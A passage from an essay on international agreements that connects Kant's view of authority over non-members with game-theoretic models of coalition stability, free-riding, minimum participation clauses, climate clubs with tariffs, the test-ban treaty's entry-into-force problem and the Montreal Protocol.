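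Section 60 also conflicts with Kant's earlier writing. In *Toward Perpetual Peace* he says that neither side in a war can be declared an unjust enemy, because that would require a judge, and that states cannot punish one another, because none is another's superior (8:346–347). He also says that no state may interfere by force in another's constitution (8:346). Kant plainly remembered the problem in 1797, since he asks in section 60 what an unjust enemy could be when each state judges its own case. He ends by calling the phrase "unjust enemy" redundant, because the state of nature is itself a condition of injustice.

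Requiring a *public* expression limits abuse somewhat, because accusers have to point to words or acts that everyone can observe, not just suspicions about what a rival secretly wants. But they still decide for themselves which acts count and what principle lies behind them. A league of many states has no more authority to make that judgment than a single state has, so the permission in section 60 is easier to defend as joint self-defence than as law enforcement. On that reading, it would let members stop a threat to themselves but not punish a state for remaining outside.

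### From property to treaties

Kant's objection to one-sided authority starts from property rights, which bind everyone, whereas contract rights bind only the other party. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his description of a contract as "the united choice of two persons". One party acquires the other's deed, meaning the performance of what the other promised (6:274). For example, a homeowner who hires someone to mend the roof gains a claim only against the repairer.

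A treaty in which two states limit their own missiles works the same way, as does a league whose members promise not to attack one another and to take their quarrels to a congress first. In both cases the members' rights are still provisional, but the members have not tried to make law for anyone left out.

A treaty that claims to forbid something to every state tries to make law for outsiders. Article 2(6) of the United Nations Charter comes close to such a claim. It directs the organization to ensure that non-members also act on its principles, so far as peace and security require. The United Nations had about fifty members when the Charter took effect in 1945. On Kant's account of authority, those members could defend themselves against an outside aggressor, but they could not make even a good law for it.

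A treaty whose members promise one another to treat outsiders in a certain way falls between these two cases. Suppose that A and B stop claiming that nobody else may fish the bank, and instead agree that their own ports will buy no fish caught there. C remains free to fish but loses some customers. Kant's principles seem to permit this, because foreigners may propose trade but have no right to it. Kant praised China and Japan for restricting European traders after their experience with them. China let them approach but not enter, and Japan admitted only the Dutch (8:359).

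A refusal to deal can still hurt as much as a prohibition. If A and B own every port within reach and refuse to let C use them, C gains very little from its freedom to fish. Kant's ban on turning away a stranger who would die as a result might also cover an embargo on food or medicine, but it would not obviously protect a fishing fleet's profits or a government's access to advanced machinery. Members that want to influence outsiders therefore have a reason to write their treaty as promises about their own conduct, even where the effect on outsiders is nearly the same as that of a prohibition.

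This way of sorting treaties is an inference from Kant's accounts of property, contract and hospitality. Kleingeld and Höffe draw conclusions about the league and the world republic, but neither settles how far a disarmament or fisheries treaty may reach.

Louden (2024), in *Out of time*, extends Kant's argument differently. He accepts that Kant designed the league only to end war. But war is evil partly because it destroys human life, so Louden argues that people should also unite against other forces that could destroy it, including climate change, pandemics and artificial intelligence. He says a properly designed league would demand that its members act against these threats. This extension is reasonable, but Kant did not make it, and it does not give the league authority over states that stay out.

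Such a league may also grow too slowly. In lectures that Louden quotes, Kant told his students that it would take thousands of years, and on another occasion many centuries. Louden doubts that humanity has that long. A league that grows by attracting its neighbours can help prevent war while it is still small, because each new member makes at least some wars less likely. It offers much less protection against a danger that one non-member could release on everybody before the league has reached that state.

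### The objection from power

Realists, who explain international politics by power and interest, would object that such arguments matter little, because strong states form leagues when it suits them, decide how outsiders will fare, and find a justification afterwards. Kant knew this view and quoted a Gallic prince who said that nature gives the stronger the prerogative of being obeyed by the weaker. He also granted that no state had ever abandoned a plan because someone cited Hugo Grotius or the other great writers on the law of nations (8:355).

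Kant's first answer was that even aggressors claim to have right on their side. He took this as evidence of a moral disposition, dormant for now, that might one day prevail. This is weak evidence, because a government that cared only about power would still talk about justice if doing so won it allies or calmed its citizens.

Kant's better answer was self-interest. War is expensive, states at peace gain from trade, and voters who bear the burdens of fighting will be slow to choose it. Kleingeld reports that over two centuries democracies did not go to war with one another, which is roughly what Kant would have hoped for. But democracies have been no more peaceful towards non-democracies than non-democracies have been towards each other. She adds that citizens of a very powerful country may decide that a war against a weaker one will benefit them, and that governments can use propaganda to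 talk voters into wars.

These findings are awkward for Kant's account of how the league spreads, because republics have been least restrained towards weaker states that are not republics, and many of the states around the powerful republic at the league's centre will at first be of that kind. The republic Kant was watching was not restrained either. Kleingeld takes his "powerful and enlightened people" to be the French, who made peace with Prussia and Spain in 1795 but by the end of the decade were expanding by conquest as Napoleon rose. Kant reportedly still hoped that Napoleon would bring perpetual peace.

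The realist therefore has good evidence against the prediction that a league will grow peacefully out from a strong centre, but this evidence does not count against what Kant says about authority. Kant can accept that A and B will get the fish if they can drive C's fleet away, but he denies that victory settles who was right (8:355). Still, a voluntary league has no force to hold its members, and a conviction that peace is a duty has seldom been enough. Whether states join and stay will depend largely on what each gains by membership and what it could get from outside without contributing.

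## How many states will stay in an agreement when non-members benefit for free?

Economists compare what a state gets as a member with what it would get outside. An agreement has *internal stability* if no member would do better by leaving, and *external stability* if no non-member would do better by joining. Claude d'Aspremont and colleagues introduced these conditions in 1983 to study price-fixing cartels, where a firm outside the cartel benefits from the high price without restricting its own sales. Environmental economists adopted them in the 1990s and found that typically only two or three countries stay in an agreement. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues, 2026) traces this result through thirty years of research.

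### A model with ten states

Suppose that n identical states can each make some effort, such as cutting pollution. Each unit of effort is worth 1 to every state, whoever makes it, so a total effort of Q gives each state a benefit of Q. An effort of q costs the state making it q²/2, so each further unit costs more than the last. A state acting alone stops at q = 1, because any further effort would cost it more than it gains.

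Now let k states form an agreement and choose the efforts that are best for them jointly. They count each unit k times, once for every member, so each of them makes an effort of k. The n − k non-members still make an effort of 1. Total effort is therefore k² + n − k, and after subtracting costs:

- each member gets k²/2 + n − k
- each non-member gets k² + n − k − 1/2.

A member that thinks of leaving has to compare its payoff with that of a non-member facing an agreement of k − 1 states, because the others will adjust their efforts once it has gone. It stays only if

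k²/2 + n − k ≥ (k − 1)² + n − (k − 1) − 1/2,

which simplifies to (k − 1)(k − 3) ≤ 0. This is true only when k lies between 1 and 3. At most three states stay, whether the world has ten states or two hundred.

A state that leaves an agreement of k members cuts its own effort from k units to 1 and saves (k² − 1)/2 in costs. But it loses the benefit of the k − 1 units it no longer provides. It also loses the benefit of another k − 1 units, because each remaining member now counts the benefit to one fewer state and does one unit less. The saving exceeds the total loss of 2(k − 1) whenever k is more than 3. In an agreement of ten, for example, a state that leaves saves 49.5 in costs and loses 18 in benefits.

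For ten states, the payoffs are as follows. A member that leaves moves to the non-member column one row up.

| Members | Total effort | Each member gets | Each non-member gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 10 | – | 9.5 |
| 2 | 12 | 10 | 11.5 |
| 3 | 16 | 11.5 | 15.5 |
| 4 | 22 | 14 | 21.5 |
| 5 | 30 | 17.5 | 29.5 |
| 6 | 40 | 22 | 39.5 |
| 7 | 52 | 27.5 | 51.5 |
| 8 | 66 | 34 | 65.5 |
| 9 | 82 | 41.5 | 81.5 |
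| 10 | 100 | 50 | – |

With three members, each member gets 11.5 and each non-member gets 15.5. A fourth state would get only 14 by joining, so it stays out. A member that left would still get 11.5, so it is indifferent between staying and leaving, and an agreement of two is also stable. If all ten states join, each gets 50, more than five times what it gets with no agreement. But a single state that left would get 81.5. If one of the remaining nine then left too, its payoff would rise from 41.5 to 65.5, and states would keep leaving until three members remained. The three-member agreement raises total effort from 10 to 16, while full cooperation would raise it to 100.

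### How robust the result is

Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, found that agreements achieve little when many countries share the resource. He reached this result with two models. In one, states decide once whether to join. In the other, they interact repeatedly and can punish cheating, but only with punishments that they would not want to call off when the time came. Carraro and Siniscalco (1993), in *Strategies for the international protection of the environment*, found that stable agreements exist but tend to include only a fraction of the negotiating countries. Members could enlarge them by paying others to join, possibly until every country was in, but only if some countries committed themselves in advance.

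In Diamantoudi and Sartzetakis's model (*Stable International Environmental Agreements*, 2006), members move first and non-members respond. With more than four countries, exactly one size of agreement is stable, and it has two, three or four members. Members' welfare at that size is close to the lowest it would be at any size.

These models mostly treat countries as identical, which is a weakness, but letting countries differ has not produced much more cooperation in them. Diamantoudi, Sartzetakis and Strantza (2018), in *International Environmental Agreements*, found that agreements were no larger when countries differed in their sensitivity to pollution. When the differences were large, only one type of country took part. Grabisch and colleagues cite work by Pavlova and de Zeeuw in which large agreements are stable, but only if they include countries that contribute little.

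Allowing several agreements at once helps somewhat. In *Climate Clubs*, Nordhaus (2015) calls the general finding the "small coalition paradox" and shows that ten identical countries would form five pairs. The average carbon price would be twice the price without any agreement and a fifth of the efficient level. In the ten-state example, five pairs would produce 20 units of effort, slightly more than a single agreement of three would.

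Finus (2008), in *Game Theoretic Research on the Design of International Environmental Agreements*, reports simulations with twelve world regions in which no agreement is stable if any region may join. Regions such as China can cut emissions cheaply, so an agreement that minimizes total cost assigns them most of the cuts, and they leave unless compensated. Regions such as the European Union, which in this model gain a lot from others' cuts and contribute little themselves, are keen to join, but their joining drives the others out. Letting members veto newcomers prevents this. With vetoes and several agreements at once, the best stable arrangement captures about 12 per cent of the possible gain from cooperation.

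Real treaties are much bigger than this. Harstad's *Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions* reports that environmental agreements average 25 members and more than three-quarters have over five. One explanation is that large agreements require little of their members. Suppose all ten states agree to make only 35 per cent of the jointly best effort, and if one left, the rest would make 35 per cent of the best effort for the smaller group. Each state then makes an effort of 3.5 instead of 10 and gets a payoff of 28.88, while a leaver would get 28.85, so nobody leaves. Total effort is 35, more than twice what the ambitious agreement of three achieves.

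Asking less of members so that they stay works less well as the number of states grows. In the same model, an agreement can require at most about 3.7 units of effort (2 + √3) from each member without driving it out, however many members there are. The ideal effort per member equals the number of states, so an agreement that kept all 190 states might obtain only about 2 per cent of the effort that would be best for them. Free-riding then appears as weak rules instead of low membership, as in the Mediterranean Plan.

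Harstad offers a more hopeful explanation. In his model, countries negotiate limits on emissions and how long the agreement will last, but each country decides how much to invest in clean technology. If an expected member stays out, the others sign for only one period and wait for it to come back. They also invest little in the meantime, because a country that arrives at the next negotiation with more clean technology has to accept deeper cuts. The holdout therefore suffers more pollution than it would if the others had signed a long agreement without it. The threat to sign only a short agreement is believable because waiting is in the others' own interest.

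Harstad's formula allows up to 21 countries to stay in the agreement if they value the next period at 90 per cent of the present one and clean technology becomes costlier at the same rate as cuts in consumption. If the agreement also fixes investment, the maximum falls back to three. The higher maximum requires that members can choose how long the agreement lasts, and that the cost of technology and the cost of consuming less are in the right balance. The limit of three therefore depends on particular assumptions about how the remaining members respond when a country is absent.

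### If one exit ends the agreement

Parkash Chander and Henry Tulkens reached the opposite conclusion by assuming instead that when a state leaves, the others stop cooperating and each acts alone. In the ten-state example, the leaver then gets 9.5 instead of 81.5. Staying is worth 50, so every state stays. States would not gain by leaving together and cooperating among themselves either, because even a group of nine would get only 41.5 each.

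In *Co-operation vs. Free Riding in International Environmental Affairs*, Tulkens (1997) contrasts this "grand stable coalition" thesis with the "small stable coalitions" thesis of Barrett, Carraro and Siniscalco. Both sides agree on the underlying economics of pollution, and he attributes their disagreement to two different notions of what makes a group stable. Chander and Tulkens also provided a formula for sharing costs. This matters when countries differ, because a state that loses from the agreement would leave regardless of how the others responded.

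Finus objects that the assumed punishment is very strong, and that a theory in which everyone cooperates cannot explain why countries so often fail to. The example supports his objection, because after one state leaves, the other nine get 41.5 each if they keep the agreement and 9.5 each if they abandon it. They would have to give up 32 each to punish the leaver, which has good reason to doubt that they would, just as the Paris Agreement did not dissolve when the United States left.

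Sometimes, when one state leaves an agreement, the remaining members would be better off if they stopped cutting emissions too. *Enforcing ‘Self-Enforcing’ International Environmental Agreements* (McEvoy and Stranlund, 2006) describes a model in which each state either cuts its emissions or does not. Cutting costs a state c and brings every state a benefit of b, where b is smaller than c. If the agreement would survive a member's exit, that member always gains by leaving, since it saves c and loses only b. The agreement therefore holds only at the smallest size at which members gain from it, which is c/b rounded up to a whole number. If one state left an agreement of that size, cutting would cost the others more than they get from it, so they would stop.

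Suppose there are a hundred states and b, the benefit each state gets from one state's cut, is 1. If cutting costs a state 2.5, three states join an agreement and each gains 0.5, although each would gain 97.5 if all hundred cut. If cutting costs 89.5, ninety states join and again gain 0.5 each, but full cooperation would bring each only 10.5. More states therefore join when there is less to gain from full cooperation. Using a model of this kind, Barrett (1998) proved more generally in *A Theory of International Co-operation* that some 200 countries can sustain full cooperation only if the gains from it are small.

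McEvoy and Stranlund add that if members must also pay for inspectors, they need more partners before joining is worthwhile. Costly enforcement therefore makes agreements rarer but larger. They thought enforcement had to be included because most of these models assume that members keep their promises, whereas the convention on trade in endangered species has seen hundreds of infractions a year.

A state considering leaving might try to predict how many others would follow, rather than assume that none or all would. Diamantoudi and Sartzetakis developed this idea, known as farsighted stability. In the ten-state example, if an indifferent member stays, it makes agreements of five and eight states stable as well as the agreement of three. If one of five members left, another would follow, and the agreement would settle at three. The first state to leave would then get 15.5, less than the 17.5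 it gets as a member. If one of eight members left, others would follow until five remained, and the first to leave would get 29.5 instead of 34. Full membership is still unstable, because the exits would stop at eight members and the first state to leave would get 65.5, more than it gets by staying.

A penalty for leaving, such as a damaged reputation, can have a similar effect. Grabisch and colleagues tested this with four countries, three harmed by pollution and one unharmed. When there is no penalty, the process always ends with an agreement between two of the harmed countries. The unharmed country gets 3.076 in an agreement of all four and 4.5 outside it, so it leaves as soon as it can. When the penalty is at least 1.424, the difference between those two payoffs, no country leaves the full agreement.

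But the cost of leaving gives countries no reason to join. In Grabisch and colleagues' example, the full agreement forms only if the unharmed country starts the process, which has a probability of 19 per cent. Otherwise two countries sign and no third country wants to join them. They argue that countries that look ahead should choose the path to full membership, since it leaves the three harmed countries better off and the unharmed one no worse off. That requires more coordination than the step-by-step process provides.

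The penalty needed to keep states from leaving may also be larger than any they face in practice. Full membership in the ten-state example would require an exit penalty of 31.5, more than three times what a state gets with no agreement at all. The modest loss of cooperation that Schmidt measured after real exits is unlikely to come close to that. A state that expected such a large penalty might refuse to join, as Helfer's dilemma about exit clauses implies.

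*Does the grand coalition form?* (Heitzig 2026) examines separately whether states ever reach full membership and whether it lasts. In its model, states can build larger agreements from smaller ones, as when two linked carbon markets join a third, and cancelling a smaller agreement cancels every larger one that contains it. Heitzig proves that full membership, once reached, always lasts, even if a single member can cancel it. States are certain to reach it if there are only three of them, if they care little about the future, or if they have less at stake in how the gains are divided than in obtaining them. Otherwise they might form and dissolve smaller agreements forever, because those who profit from the current arrangement can refuse to sign the final one. Whether this can happen under Heitzig's final definitions is an open problem. The model assumes that states can make side payments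 of any size, which governments seldom can.

### Minimum participation clauses

A treaty can specify that it will not take effect unless enough states ratify it. If the ten states require all ten to ratify, a state that refuses gets 9.5 and a state that ratifies gets 50. No state can free-ride, because the treaty provides no benefits until everyone has joined. With a threshold of eight, the eight that ratify would also have reason to stay in, since each gets 34 and would get only 9.5 if it pulled out before the treaty took effect. But the two states outside would each get 65.5, so every government would want to be one of them.

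The clause works only until the treaty takes effect, because a treaty normally stays in force when membership falls. A state could therefore ratify as the tenth member, wait for the treaty to take effect, give notice of withdrawal and collect 81.5. To prevent this, the drafters would have to make the treaty end if membership falls too low, and the other nine states would have to resist signing a new one without the state that left.

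A high threshold also works only if every state whose ratification it requires prefers the treaty to no treaty. If one of the ten refuses for reasons of its own, the other nine get 9.5 each instead of the 41.5 they could have had from a treaty among themselves.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which would prohibit all nuclear explosions, shows how long such a refusal can last. The Geneva conference that negotiated the treaty worked by consensus and could not agree on the text, so the UN General Assembly adopted it by vote on 10 September 1996. According to Reaching Critical Will's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)*, the treaty takes effect 180 days after 44 named states have ratified it. These were the conference members with nuclear power or research reactors, and presumably the ones whose absence would have worried the others most.

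Thirty years later the treaty is still not in force. In July 2026 Tonga became the 179th state to ratify, according to the treaty organization's press release *Tonga Ratifies CTBT, Completing Treaty Universalisation in Pacific Region* (CTBTO, 2026). But only 35 of the 44 states whose ratification is required have ratified, according to a declaration by the treaty's supporters published by the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan. NTI's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)* (2024) lists eight of the missing nine. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed without ratifying, and India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed. The ninth is Russia, which *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty at divisive time* (Lederer, 2026) includes among the states refusing to ratify. The 144 ratifications by states outside the required group cannot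 replace any of the nine, so North Korea alone could keep the treaty out of force indefinitely.

NTI notes that inspectors cannot visit a suspected test site until the treaty is in force. Lederer reports that in late 2025 President Trump accused Russia and China of carrying out tests, which both deny. An inspection might help settle such a dispute. The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026) adds that funding problems threaten the monitoring system.

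Still, the treaty has done more than its legal status suggests. Its monitoring stations already operate and detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests. *30 years later* (2026), by IPPNW, an international physicians' movement against nuclear weapons, maintains that the treaty works because every signatory complies. Trump's accusations cast some doubt on that, and both the United States and Russia threatened in late 2025 to resume testing. A moratorium that each government can end on its own is a poor substitute for a treaty with inspections, but it has been much better than nothing.

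A lower threshold, or one that any states could meet, would have brought the treaty into force long ago, but its members would have been bound by a ban while some nuclear powers stayed free to test. Whether that is worse than the present situation depends on how much harm one state outside the ban can do.

### When one holdout spoils the result

In the cases so far, each state's effort has had some value whatever the others did, but a *weakest-link good* requires every state to contribute. Eradicating a contagious disease is an example, because an outbreak that continues in one country can spread again to all the others.

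Suppose that each of ten states gives up 2 units of benefit by restraining itself, and that each gains 10 units if all ten do so but nothing otherwise. If all ten restrain themselves, each has a net gain of 8. A state that then stops saves 2 but loses 10, which leaves it with nothing. No member wants to leave, so the agreement holds without penalties, barriers to exit or a participation clause.

But if one state refuses, the other nine pay 2 each and get nothing. They are then better off refusing too, so the agreement either includes everyone or achieves nothing. The state that refused isn't free-riding, because there is no benefit for it to enjoy.

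Doubt about the others can therefore do as much damage as an actual refusal. In this setting, self-interest gives a state reason to demand the assurance Kant called for. Because it risks 2 to gain 10, a state will restrain itself only if it thinks there is more than a one-in-five chance that all nine others will too. If it judges each of the nine separately, it has to consider each at least 84 per cent reliable. Among 190 states, the figure rises above 99 per cent.

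How the others can respond depends on why the holdout refuses. If it cannot afford the 2, the others should be willing to pay it, because together they stand to gain 72. A state that knows this may pretend to be poorer or more reluctant than it is. But a state that sees no benefit in the common goal, or profits from preventing it, may refuse any payment. Then the other nine can only protect themselves separately, as countries do when they vaccinate their own people against a disease that persists elsewhere. Because such partial protection is possible, few real goods depend as completely on every state taking part as the one in this example.

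### Kant's prediction and the treaties it fits

Kant claimed that a legal order with a gap in it must finally collapse. This is true for a pure weakest-link good, where the collapse may happen quickly, but not for an ordinary public good. Three states can keep their agreement indefinitely with seven outside it, although it achieves less than it would with all ten. The seven have reason to want it to continue, since they get more from it than the members do.

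Climate treaties mostly fit the free-riding model. One country's cuts help every country a little, and no single holdout cancels that benefit. The likely result is either a small, ambitious agreement or a broad one with modest demands. Non-members may also offset part of the cuts by emitting more. In the four-country example of Grabisch and colleagues, when two countries reduce their emissions by a total of 1.31 units, a third increases its own by 0.06, or about 5 per cent of the cut.

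On the fishing bank, that percentage depends on the size of C's fleet, so the treaty can fit either model. C is an ordinary free-rider if it has only a few boats, but if it has enough to take all the fish that A and B leave, the stock becomes a weakest-link good.

The assumption that one state's exit ends the agreement holds for a treaty between two states, such as a missile treaty between rivals. It can also roughly hold for a larger treaty if a few members matter much more to one another than the other members do.

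The test ban seems to be a case of this sort, since it can apparently survive some holdouts but not others. North Korea has tested six times, yet the larger powers have kept up their restraint. A test by the United States or Russia would be more dangerous. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, warned in August 2026 that any resumption could set off reciprocal tests and an arms race. The drafters nevertheless gave each of 44 states the same power to block the treaty, as if any single holdout would make everyone else's restraint pointless.

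Some agreements face neither problem, because they can keep their benefits from outsiders. Finus gives NATO, the European Union and the World Trade Organization as examples, and suggests that this and their control over who may join partly explain their stability. A climate treaty cannot limit a cooler atmosphere to its members, but it can add a benefit that members can withhold, such as access to their markets. Nordhaus proposed a tariff on non-members' exports for this reason.

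## Can penalties and rewards bring non-members in?

Members can try to bring a non-member in by making it worse off outside or better off inside. In the ten-state example, a state that leaves an agreement of k members gains (k − 1)(k − 3)/2, so the agreement holds if a state loses at least that much by staying outside. A penalty of 4 is enough to keep five members together, but keeping all ten requires 31.5.

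A small group of members may be unable to penalize a non-member enough to make it join. If they tax its exports, the damage depends on how many of them do so, because the non-member still trades freely with everyone else. Suppose the treaty requires the full effort of 10 units from every member, however few there are. Joining then raises a state's costs by 49.5, while its extra effort brings it only 9 in benefits, so it is 40.5 worse off before counting tariffs. If each member's tariff costs a non-member 10, four members can inflict a loss of only 40, so no other state joins. Those four will also leave, since each would then face tariffs from only three others. With six members, each would lose 50 by leaving, so they stay, and the other four states join them.

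A less demanding treaty can bring in non-members with much weaker penalties. If it requires 5 units of effort from each state, joining leaves a state only 8 worse off on balance, and a single member's tariff is enough to make it join. The ten states then produce 50 units of effort instead of 100.

Rewards have a different limit. If a tenth state joins an agreement of nine, the nine gain 8.5 each, or 76.5 in total, which is more than enough to compensate the tenth state for the 31.5 it loses. But any of the nine could also ask for payment to stay. Each of the ten would get 81.5 as the only non-member, so satisfying them all would take 815, and full cooperation yields only 500 in total. Payments can bring in a few reluctant states, but they cannot keep a demanding agreement stable by themselves.

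Nordhaus leaves payments out of his climate proposal because members could also quarrel over them endlessly. If three regions share a gain of 300 equally but a majority can change the split, two of them can agree to take 110 each and leave the third with 80. The third can then offer one of them a better deal, and the bargaining can continue this way indefinitely. Nordhaus makes an exception only for the poorest countries, which would not have to take on the club's obligations until they reached middle income.

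### A climate club with a tariff

The members of Nordhaus's club agree on a minimum price for carbon dioxide emissions, which each can reach through a tax or a market in permits. They also put the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members, whether or not producing them caused much pollution. Nordhaus chose a uniform tariff because it is meant to make states join, and because a non-member's emissions do harm even when they come from making goods it never exports.

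He tested the idea in a model of 15 regions, some of them single countries, such as the United States and India, and others groups of countries. Each region joins if joining raises its own income, after counting climate damage, the cost of cutting emissions and the effects on trade. The model covers 44 combinations of four carbon prices ($12.50, $25, $50 and $100 a ton) and eleven tariffs (from zero to 10 per cent).

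No region joins at a zero tariff, whatever the carbon price. At carbon prices of $12.50 and $25 a ton, most or all regions join even at very low tariffs, and a tariff of 2 or 3 per cent is enough for full membership. At $50, a 5 per cent tariff secures more than 90 per cent of the possible gain from cooperation. But at $100, some regions stay out even at a 10 per cent tariff. With moderate tariffs, the world's actual average carbon price is lower when the club aims for $100 than when it aims for $50.

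The scheme works less well at a carbon price of $100 because the cost of joining rises steeply with the carbon price, while the damage from a given tariff does not. When the efficient price is $25, a country that suffers a tenth of the world's climate damage would choose a price of $2.50 by itself, so it would have to raise its price by $22.50 to join. When the efficient price is $100, it would choose $10 and have to raise its price by $90. Many regions then prefer to pay the tariff, which leaves few members to impose it and makes staying out even cheaper. The same thing happened to the group of four in the ten-state example.

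One of his examples shows what the United States would gain or lose if every other high-income country had joined a club with a $25 carbon price.

| US$ billion a year | US inside the club | US outside the club |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of cutting emissions | −11.9 | −0.3 |
| Climate damage avoided | 10.7 | 7.3 |
| Result with no tariff | −1.2 | 7.0 |
| Trade effect of a 4% tariff | 36.7 | −15.6 |
| Result with the tariff | 35.5 | −8.6 |

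Joining costs the United States $8.2 billion a year without a tariff, but gains it $44.1 billion with a 4 per cent tariff. Most of the change comes from the $36.7 billion that the United States earns by taxing other non-members, and that income would disappear as they joined. But the $15.6 billion penalty for staying out exceeds the $8.2 billion cost of joining, so the penalty alone would be enough to make joining worthwhile.

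Some regions join the club much more often than others. Canada joins in 88 per cent of the combinations that include a tariff, India in 53 per cent and South Africa in 45 per cent. South Africa's economy emits a lot of carbon for its size, so it must choose between expensive cuts and a penalty on its exports. Even so, Nordhaus finds that every region would be better off with a modest carbon price and a tariff than with no club. That includes regions that stay outside, as long as the tariff is not too high, because they benefit from the members' cuts.

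He also used the model to examine the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty that set binding limits for industrialized countries but had no penalty for staying out. He started each simulation with the countries that had originally accepted limits, and every time the agreement collapsed until no region cooperated. He concludes that the treaty "was doomed from the start". This is weaker evidence than it seems, because no region in the model ever joins a club that has no tariff. The simulations show that starting with a large membership does not help, but they do not test the assumption that states care only about their own income.

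The favourable results depend on two further assumptions about trade. One is that a country gains by imposing a small tariff, because foreign sellers lower their prices to keep its customers. The other is that nobody retaliates. To prevent retaliation, Nordhaus would amend international trade law to permit the club's tariffs and forbid any response to them. He warns of serious dangers to the trading system and presents the club as an extended example rather than a treaty proposal.

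### When non-members hit back

Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, object that a promise not to retaliate is not believable. A country keeps its tariffs low because it expects others to do the same, so a non-member that faces a new tariff has a strong reason to impose one in return.

In their model there are N identical countries. Let T be what a country gains from free trade with one partner, compared with a tariff war between the two. Let F be what it saves by not contributing to the public good. If k of the other N − 1 countries have joined the club, a country that joins keeps free trade with those k but loses it with the N − 1 − k that are still outside. It will join only if

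T × [k − (N − 1 − k)] ≥ F,

which is the same as k ≥ (N − 1)/2 + F/(2T).

More than half of the other countries must therefore have joined before another country gains by joining. A country considering only trade would side with the larger bloc, and the club has to be larger still to make up for what the country loses by contributing. If F is greater than T × (N − 1), no number of members is enough. In the ten-state example with the full effort of 10 units, retaliation raises the number of existing members needed to attract another from five to seven.

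Retaliation also makes a club harder to start, because the first member ends up in a tariff war with the whole world. Without retaliation, the first member may profit by taxing everyone else's goods, and the club can grow one country at a time. When non-members can retaliate, it is always possible that every country stays out, and staying out is the safer choice for a country that has no idea what the others will do.

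A minimum participation clause can avoid this problem if it is set at the tipping point, the number of members above which every remaining country prefers to join. Countries can then sign early without risk.

Barrett and Dannenberg tested the argument on 400 students in Germany, in groups of five. Over 25 rounds, each player decided whether to contribute to a public good. For the first five rounds, trade and the public good were separate, and every player received the benefits of free trade automatically. The groups then voted four times, five rounds apart, on whether to link the two, which would start a tariff war between contributors and non-contributors. In half the groups, one player's vote was enough to link them. In the other half, linking needed three or four votes, depending on the tipping point, and the players who had voted for it had to contribute for the next five rounds.

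The results for the last five rounds were as follows.

| Rule for linking | Value of trade | Groups that linked | Contributions in those groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote is enough | High | 80% | 94% |
| Binding agreement | High | 95% | 99% |
| One vote is enough | Low | 75% | 72% |
| Binding agreement | Low | 75% | 100% |

In groups that kept trade separate, players made only 17 to 36 per cent of the possible contributions in those rounds. Linking therefore helped greatly when enough players joined, but it was risky when a single player could start it. In 15 of the 18 cases where a group linked and then failed to coordinate, it failed again or gave up.

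The binding agreement was safer but slower. When trade was worth little, every group in which one vote was enough linked trade to the public good at the first opportunity, compared with 40 per cent of the groups that needed an agreement. A majority vote that did not bind those who voted for it worked no better than letting one player decide. Barrett and Dannenberg (2022), in *The Decision to Link Trade Agreements to the Supply of Global Public Goods*, also conclude that success requires both a majority and a commitment by that majority.

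Casari and Tavoni (2024) ran a harsher test in *Climate clubs in the laboratory*, where imposing a penalty reduced a player's own earnings and the penalized player could retaliate. They put 315 students in Bologna into groups of three, with players representing a small, a medium and a large country, and ran five versions of the game. In each of 30 rounds, a player received 12 points and either kept them all or contributed them all. Each player ended the round with 12 points if nobody contributed and 18 if everyone did.

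Players gave up 1 point for each player they punished. The penalty took 8 points from the small country, 5 from the medium one and 2 from the large one, much as a tariff hurts a small economy more than a large one. In the club version, players could choose a treaty option. If at least one other player also chose it, the treaty committed them to contribute and to punish those who did not.

| | No club or penalties | Club |
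|---|---|---|
| Players who meant to contribute | 44% | 65% |
| Players who did contribute | 44% | 56% |
| Points per round before penalties | 14.76 | 15.37 |
| Points per round after penalties | 14.76 | 13.74 |

The rise of 22 percentage points in the first row overstates the club's effect, because some players who chose the treaty option found no partner and kept their points. Actual contributions rose by 13 percentage points, just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.07). The extra cooperation earned each player 0.61 points per round, but each lost 1.63 points to penalties and retaliation, so players were worse off overall than those without a club.

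The loss fell mainly on the small country. In the club it earned 12.8 points a round, against 14.7 for the large country. Without a club, it had earned slightly more than the large country. A threat that a large country can ignore may force a small one to comply, so a club of this kind can discipline small states rather than the biggest polluters, which are often large economies.

The participants were students playing for a few euros, and three players are too few to show how a club grows. But the losses are simple to explain, because penalties use up resources only while somebody is refusing to cooperate. In groups where everyone contributed, nobody paid for penalties. A trade penalty costs members least when the threat deters so well that they rarely have to impose it, or when each use costs them little.

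### The Montreal Protocol

The members of the Montreal Protocol found a penalty of this kind. The treaty limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet radiation. It first covered chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were then common in refrigerators and spray cans, and halons, which were used in fire extinguishers. States adopted the protocol in September 1987, and it took effect in January 1989.

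A threshold kept the agreement from starting too small. Under the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 16*, at least eleven members had to ratify, and together they had to account for at least two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of the chemicals. Because the threshold counted consumption as well as states, any state outside would lose access to most of the market from the start. Barrett and Dannenberg interpret the threshold as a tipping point like the one in their model.

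The original trade rules in the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 4* required members to stop importing the controlled chemicals from non-members within a year. Members also agreed to ban imports of products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators, after drawing up a list of them. They had to discourage exports of the technology for making the chemicals and could not subsidize them. The later version of *Article 4* also bans exports of the chemicals to non-members, starting in 1993 for CFCs, so a non-member that wanted to keep using CFCs would eventually have to make its own.

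The rules exempt a non-member if the members find that it fully meets the treaty's limits and has supplied data to prove it. The ban therefore punishes a state for what it does to the ozone layer rather than for declining to join. This makes the ban easier to defend on Kant's terms than a penalty for refusing to join, since a non-member can avoid the ban without accepting the members' authority.

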